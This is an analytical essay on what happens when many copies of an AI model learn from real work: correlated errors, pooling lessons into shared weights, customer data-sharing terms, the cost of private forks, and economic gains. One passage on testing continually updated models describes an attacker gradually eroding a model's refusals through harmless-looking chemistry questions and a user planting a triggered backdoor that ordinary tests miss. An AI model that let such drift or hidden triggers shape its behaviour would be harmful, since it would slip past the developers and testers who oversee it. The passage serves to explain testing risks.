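In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people working separately on the same complex problem. Each person could see some of the others' solutions and copied any that was better than their own. Otherwise, they tried a small change to their own solution. When everyone could see everyone else's solutions, the group improved quickly but ended up with worse solutions than a group in which solutions spread slowly. Everyone adopted an early good solution and stopped working on alternatives that might have led to better ones.

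Copies that instantly share what they learn resemble the fully connected group. Suppose early evidence suggests that customers with a broken kettle are happiest with a refund. If every copy immediately starts offering refunds, none will learn whether a free repair would have kept more customers.

Later studies are less consistent. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reviews several. In one, imprecise copying preserved enough variety that sharing information widely still helped. In computer simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic found that the effect of a network depends on how its members choose whom to copy. In an experiment with people, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer found that those who communicated now and then could do better than those in constant contact.

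The effect of sharing also depends on what is shared. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a complex problem to solve and varied who was connected to whom. People in tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. A firm might therefore gain by giving every copy the same facts while letting them draw different conclusions.

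### How overlap shrinks a crowd

Suppose n copies each estimate the same quantity, such as how long a roof will last. Their errors are equally large on average, with variance σ², and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. The n copies are therefore worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

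independent estimates. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.01, a million copies are worth about 100.

The limit comes from the part of the error that all the copies share. If a typical error is 10 years and the correlation ρ is 0.01, the shared part of the variance is 1 and the individual part is 99. Averaging removes nearly all of the individual part but leaves a shared error of about one year. For example, the copies may all have learned from a handbook that is wrong about the climate. A million copies would keep at least half their value only if the correlation were no more than about one in a million.

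The formula applies when copies estimate the same quantity, but not when they search for a solution that only one of them needs to find. If each copy independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. The table compares the two kinds of work.

| Copies | Independent estimates they are worth, if ρ = 0.01 | Chance of finding the rare solution |
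|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.995% |

Going from 10,000 copies to a million makes an unlikely success nearly certain in the search but barely improves the estimate. OpenAI's work on a Navier–Stokes proof was a search of this kind. A search can still fail because the copies share blind spots. If there is a 30 percent chance that the solution needs an idea no copy would ever try, the chance of success stays below 70 percent however many copies take part.

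A contest for the best idea falls between the two. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent ideas is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. A correlation of 0.01 between ideas lowers these figures by only half a percent, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers them by 29 percent. Similarly, March argued that a firm's independent projects may do worse on average than one coordinated effort but have a better chance of producing the winner when there are many competitors. The firm benefits only if it can recognize the best idea.

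Some lessons learned on the job are so rare that few copies will ever come across them. If a lesson comes up for one copy in 100 each year, a thousand copies will almost certainly find it within the year, and the next thousand will mostly find it again. If it comes up for one copy in 100,000, a thousand copies would probably miss it, but a million would probably find it. Patel guesses, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing important that the others had missed. His guess is more plausible for consulting than for medicine, where a drug reaction that affects one patient in 100,000 can be worth finding.

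### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

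The same researchers simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so some of the agreement between models may have been correct.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the overlap formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models would provide more than about 2.6 independent votes.

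The panel of nine models got 72.0 percent right, and its best member got 71.8 percent. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

By the same measure, human votes were worth 5.79. That comparison favors people, because the researchers treated the majority human answer as correct, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. The shortfall among the models is still large, even though they came from different companies.

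Repeated answers from one model are closer to what a firm would get from copies. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models solve each school math problem 32 times and counted the answers as votes. The 32 votes came within 2 to 4 percent of the most that any number of votes could be worth. By the overlap formula, they were worth only about two independent votes, because a model tends to get the same problems right or wrong each time.

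Voting can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. Someone who could recognize the correct answer would gain much more from the group than someone who could only count votes.

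All these tests gave the models identical questions. Copies in a thousand offices would see different customers and different results, so their mistakes in learning from experience might overlap less. But they would interpret what they saw with the same weights, and a bias in those weights would affect every office.

### Do models also have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time." They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. For the metaphor, most answers from 25 models clustered around "time is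 a river", with a smaller group around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing these answers with unrelated ones exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When the researchers paired answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original answers did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Neither group compared the models with people answering the same requests.

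Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. "River" appeared in 80.5 percent of them and "weaver" in 13.6 percent, and there were many rarer images. When the researchers left out the roughly one in six answers that offered several metaphors, the river's share rose to 85 percent. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. The original description of two clusters was therefore inaccurate, but the models do rely heavily on one metaphor. The researchers also showed that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

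### Making the copies differ

A firm can make copies of one model answer differently by making their word choices more random or by giving them different instructions. Yu and colleagues tested varied instructions with five models on 12 benchmarks, and the correlation fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 16 percent. A reduction of that size from a correlation of 0.5 would raise the limit from 2 independent votes to about 2.4.

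Using different models is another option. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that choosing the most accurate models is best only if their errors are independent. Otherwise, a weaker model that makes different mistakes may add more. The limited results in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also suggest that diversity helps. Among four team designs that voted on science questions, the one with the least overlap scored 87.5 percent and the one with the most scored 81.3 percent. But the pattern did not hold between the other two designs, where the one with more overlap did better.

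A firm can also keep groups apart for a while and let them compare results later, as OpenAI did in its search for a proof. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that programming agents learned more over a long series of tasks when each kept its own memory than when they all shared one. This is probably because the agents had different jobs, and a lesson from the one that tested the code could mislead the one that wrote it. So separate memories may help for reasons other than variety.

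A firm can maintain variety more easily among copies than among employees. In March's simulation, the members who learned slowly supplied the variety, but those who learned quickly gained most from it. He noted that individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, even when the organization needs some of them to. A firm that owns its copies can order 5 percent of them to ignore the latest lessons and try something else. It can also start some copies without the shared notes, which gives it the fresh views of new recruits without losing anyone experienced.

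Patel expects variety to increase without such measures. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he argues that there are fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all trained on roughly the same data, and that learning from different jobs would make them truly different. But he also expects developers to pool what separate versions learn into one main model. The more often they do that, the less time the versions have to grow apart. Patel supports his case for the automated firm with Henrich's link between large populations and invention, but that link would hold for copies only to the extent that they grew apart.

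### Waiting for results

Some lessons take a long time to learn because real-world feedback is slow. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems can't become good at most work by practicing inside a data center. Most written material about a job describes it without recording how anyone did it, and a simulation can't include customer preferences that nobody has discovered yet. Reed compares this to planning for weeks to win a complicated board game, only for the plan to fail within minutes of playing real opponents. The argument relies on such examples rather than measurements, and Reed presents it half-jokingly. It also supports putting many copies to work in real jobs, where they could collect the missing experience.

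But those copies can't make results arrive sooner. If a new pricing policy takes a year to show its effects, a firm can complete ten rounds of learning in ten years, whether it has one copy or a million. With more copies it can try more policies in each round, but a policy based on the first year's results has to wait until the second year. Cursor, which can release an improved model every five hours, could in principle complete about 1,750 rounds a year.

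A million copies could gather 2,700 years of experience in a day, but it would all come from that one day. They would learn nothing about how customers behave in a recession unless one happened to be under way.

It can also be hard to tell which action caused a result. Suppose a new sales method raises a branch's annual sales by 1 percent, while sales normally differ from branch to branch by about 10 percent for other reasons. The firm would need about 800 branches using the method and 800 without it for the gain to be twice the uncertainty in the comparison. Adding copies within a branch would not help, because they would all see the same sales figures. And a company that merges with a rival can't see what would have happened if it had stayed independent.

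Slow results also bias what a firm learns. March observed that learners improve faster at things whose effects are quick, clear and close by. An AI sales agent might learn within a day that discounts close deals, but take much longer to learn that regular customers had begun to wait for them. If the firm shared every lesson with all its copies as soon as the evidence looked strong, they would all be offering discounts long before any of them had noticed this effect.

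## What does pooling cost, and who allows it?

Once a lesson is in the weights, a developer can send it to a million copies for almost nothing. Getting it into the weights is slower, partly because the lesson often starts in a customer session that the developer has promised not to train on. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in, so much of the work that could teach a model a job isn't pooled.

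### From one session to every copy

Suppose an AI agent is repairing an online shop's software. It finds that the payment service reports a sale as complete before the money arrives, so the shop has been shipping goods that nobody paid for. The fix is to wait for a second message before shipping. Many other shops probably have the same fault.

The shop first has to let the developer use the session. People have to make that decision, though software can check the resulting yes-or-no setting instantly. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, only an owner of the organization's account can turn sharing on, and in doing so the owner confirms that the shop has the right to share the data. OpenAI also asks customers to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary. A shop that uses another company's licensed code may have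 to ask that company first.

The developer then needs to know whether the fix worked. Some evidence is easy to collect, such as whether the tests pass and whether the programmer keeps the edit. Cursor relies on reactions like these, so it can turn users' sessions into an improved model in five hours. But the shop won't know whether it has stopped losing money until it does its accounts, which the developer may never see.

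Next, the developer has to remove private details. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes software that separates chats from the user's ID and filters or disguises sensitive data. Software is good at finding things with a fixed form, such as access keys, but much worse at recognizing trade secrets. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can agree to send in a transcript to help improve the product, though not to train models. Software removes known kinds of access key from the transcript but sends the source code unchanged.

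Sometimes the lesson itself is confidential. For example, a shop's rule for spotting fraudulent orders may contain no names and still be valuable to its competitors.

Training needs little human work, although it uses computing power and can weaken old abilities. Testing is harder to speed up. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that developers should ideally test a system after every change, but that this isn't feasible when changes are frequent and differ from user to user. If a full round of tests took a week, a model updated every five hours would change 33 times before the results came in.

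It's also hard to know what to test for. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked more about goblins after its developer rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. They also describe how an attacker might gradually change what a model refuses to do by sending it a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel worries that a user could plant a backdoor in the model everyone uses. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a certain trigger, so ordinary tests would miss it unless they included the trigger.

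Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a system through many simulated histories before release, then forecasting how it will change in use. They warn that such forecasts may have fundamental limits. Patel thinks if governments want to check these models, they should inspect developers every month or quarter, because a model that changes daily has no single moment of release.

Releasing a new version of a model takes little effort. *MinT* (2026), a report by Mind Lab, describes software that loads the new version in the background, offers it to users only when it is ready, and keeps older versions so the operator can go back to them. Going back corrects later answers, but it can't recover goods that shops have already shipped because of bad advice.

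### What a private fork costs to run

A customer that won't share its sessions could still have a model that learns from its own work if the developer gave it a separate copy. Patel argues that this would be very expensive for small customers. His example is DeepSeek V3, which runs efficiently only when it is writing more than about 2,400 pieces of text at once.

Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, explained the figure in an interview with Patel, an investor in the company. To write the next token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. They do this once, however many users are waiting, and then do the multiplications separately for each user. With only a few users, the chips spend nearly all their time reading while their arithmetic units sit idle. The two jobs take equally long when

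users = (multiplications per second / weights read per second) × (all weights / weights used per token) ≈ 300 × 8 = 2,400

The estimate of 2,400 users is probably low. It is 300, a figure typical of current chips, times 8, because Pope assumed that DeepSeek V3 uses an eighth of its weights for each token. But he also said that the model has 700 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token, and that ratio would raise the estimate to about 5,700 users.

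Below 2,400 users, this simple model implies that the cost of each token rises in proportion.

| Pieces of text the fork is writing at once | Cost per token, compared with a full batch |
|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 |
| 240 | 10 times |
| 24 | 100 times |
| 1 | 2,400 times |

The calculation leaves out the time the chips spend reading each user's context, which can narrow the gap. Pope said running a model without batching could cost a thousand times more, while Patel estimated 100 times or more for a single user.

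Pope calculated that a full batch of 2,000 would produce about 128,000 tokens a second, roughly a thousandth of the traffic he remembered Google reporting for its Gemini models. A bank with thousands of agents working day and night could generate enough traffic to fill a fork's batches, but a dental practice would generate too little.

Forks become much cheaper to store and run if the lessons go into low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights that developers train while the model's own weights stay frozen. Suppose one block of a model's weights has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 stores its change to that block as the product of two tables, one 4,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,000, which together contain 128,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. Customers with different adapters can share a batch, because the chips read the large weights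 once for everybody and then apply each customer's small correction.

vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running models, gives the example of five customers who each use only 10 percent of a chip. With separate models they need five chips, but with adapters they can share one.

The adapters still take up memory. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a company that uses hundreds of them. Each is about 1 percent the size of the model, or 2 gigabytes, so 500 take up a terabyte. If each of the 2,400 users in a batch had a different adapter of that size, the adapters together would be 24 times as large as the model. Operators therefore load only the adapters that customers are using. Mind Lab built a catalog of a million adapters this way, but found that loading a new one could slow down service for other customers.

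Patel's cost estimate applies only if a company's lessons require changes to all the weights, as he acknowledges. It's unclear how much of an employee's experience would fit into 1 percent of a model. Adapters are also hard to combine with frequent pooling, because each one adjusts a particular version of the main model. If the developer changed that model every five hours, customers might have to retest or retrain their adapters just as often.

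### Whose sessions can enter the pool

The table summarizes the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* and related pages, and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which covers its programming assistant, Copilot.

| Developer | Individual users | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
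| OpenAI | May train on their content unless they opt out | No training unless they opt in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it | No training unless they opt in, through a program that covers only Claude Code |
| GitHub | Since April 24, 2026, trains on Copilot sessions unless users opt out | The 2026 change doesn't apply to Business and Enterprise plans |

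Anthropic used to train on individuals' chats only if they turned the setting on. Since September 2025, they have had to turn it off if they object (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). But the firm-specific work that Patel wants AI to learn happens largely on business accounts, where training is still off by default.

Competition between developers divides the pool further. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub can share the data with its owner, Microsoft, but not with outside companies that develop models. If OpenAI's copies learn the payment fix, Anthropic's will have to discover it independently or wait until somebody publishes it.

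Clients of the same developer may also compete with each other. Suppose two insurers use copies of one model, and the first lets the developer train on its sessions. The model might learn how that insurer prices flood cover and then help the second undercut it. A consulting firm can handle this by giving rival clients separate teams that don't know what the other has learned. That separation disappears when both clients use the same pooled weights. A private model restores it, and OpenAI promises that customers' custom models are theirs alone, but then nobody else benefits from what the model learns.

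A customer can leave Anthropic's program at any time but can't fully withdraw what it has shared. Anthropic keeps the sessions it has already received for up to two years, and leaving doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

### Pressure to share

Developers already reward some customers for sharing data. OpenAI gives eligible customers up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models, and up to 10 million on smaller ones, for traffic they share. Customers who share their data when they customize a model through reinforcement learning pay less to run the customized model.

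These offers are unlikely to sway a large firm. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second would use up the first allowance in under six hours, even without counting the text it reads. Enterprise customers can't share their ordinary traffic. Anthropic also offered a discount, set to end on July 31, 2025, to organizations that joined its program.

Patel expects much stronger pressure on companies to allow training on their work if models come to improve mainly through real work. Developers might then subsidize customers who let them train on difficult, valuable work, much as Google gives away search. They might also deny their best models to companies that refuse. A company that kept its methods private could end up with a worse model than its competitors.

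Patel also thinks the leading developer would pull further ahead, because the best model would attract more customers with harder tasks, and their feedback would improve it. The size of the developer's lead would depend on how much the lessons overlapped. If most sessions taught the same things, a smaller developer could learn nearly as much from a fraction of the sessions, and the leader's advantage would come mainly from rare lessons.

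Competition would also leave less time for testing. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned from their users, a developer that waited four months would miss four months of learning that a rival could get by releasing a weaker model sooner.

### What faster learning would be worth

Beraja and Talamàs estimated that United States output could double. They based this estimate on data about how workplaces age, not on tests of AI. In 2023, workplaces more than 46 years old were about 2.7 times as large as the average workplace. Workplaces that reach this age have an expected total lifespan of 68 years, compared with 10 years for the average workplace.

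If new firms could skip the years before maturity, and founders avoided ventures that wouldn't last, output as a multiple of today's would be

output = (size ratio × lifespan ratio)^(1 − ν)

ν measures how much more a firm can produce by hiring more people. At the value they use, 0.75, a firm that doubles its workforce raises its output by only 68 percent. The formula then gives (2.69 × 7.00)^0.25 ≈ 2.08, so output would rise by 108 percent. Output would be 2.4 times today's level if ν were 0.7, and 1.8 times if it were 0.8.

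Longer lifespans alone would raise output by 63 percent, which is 58 percent of the total gain. Higher productivity alone would raise output by 28 percent, which is 26 percent of the gain. The rest comes from the two effects multiplying.

The technology would be worth less if it let firms skip fewer years of learning.

| Years of learning that firms skip | Rise in output | Share of the rise from longer lifespans alone |
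|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 74% |
| 11 | 37% | 73% |
| 21 | 57% | 70% |
| 47 | 108% | 58% |

Lifespans matter this much because Beraja and Talamàs assume that the same number of firms starts every year, so there are more firms at any one time if each lasts longer. But the number of firms might instead depend on something scarce, such as capable managers. The gain from longer lifespans would then disappear, leaving about 28 percent, or somewhat more if the weakest firms closed sooner.

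The industries with the most to gain aren't necessarily those where AI is easiest to use. Couriers have the largest potential gain, as their output could rise to 3.4 times its present level, but language models can speed up relatively few of their tasks. Across industries, the correlation between potential gain and exposure to language models is only 0.1, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Pooling might also give young firms less than the estimate assumes. A new shop could get a general lesson, such as the payment fix, from the shared model. But many of the methods that make older firms more productive are private, and an established firm has little reason to let its AI provider teach them to new competitors.
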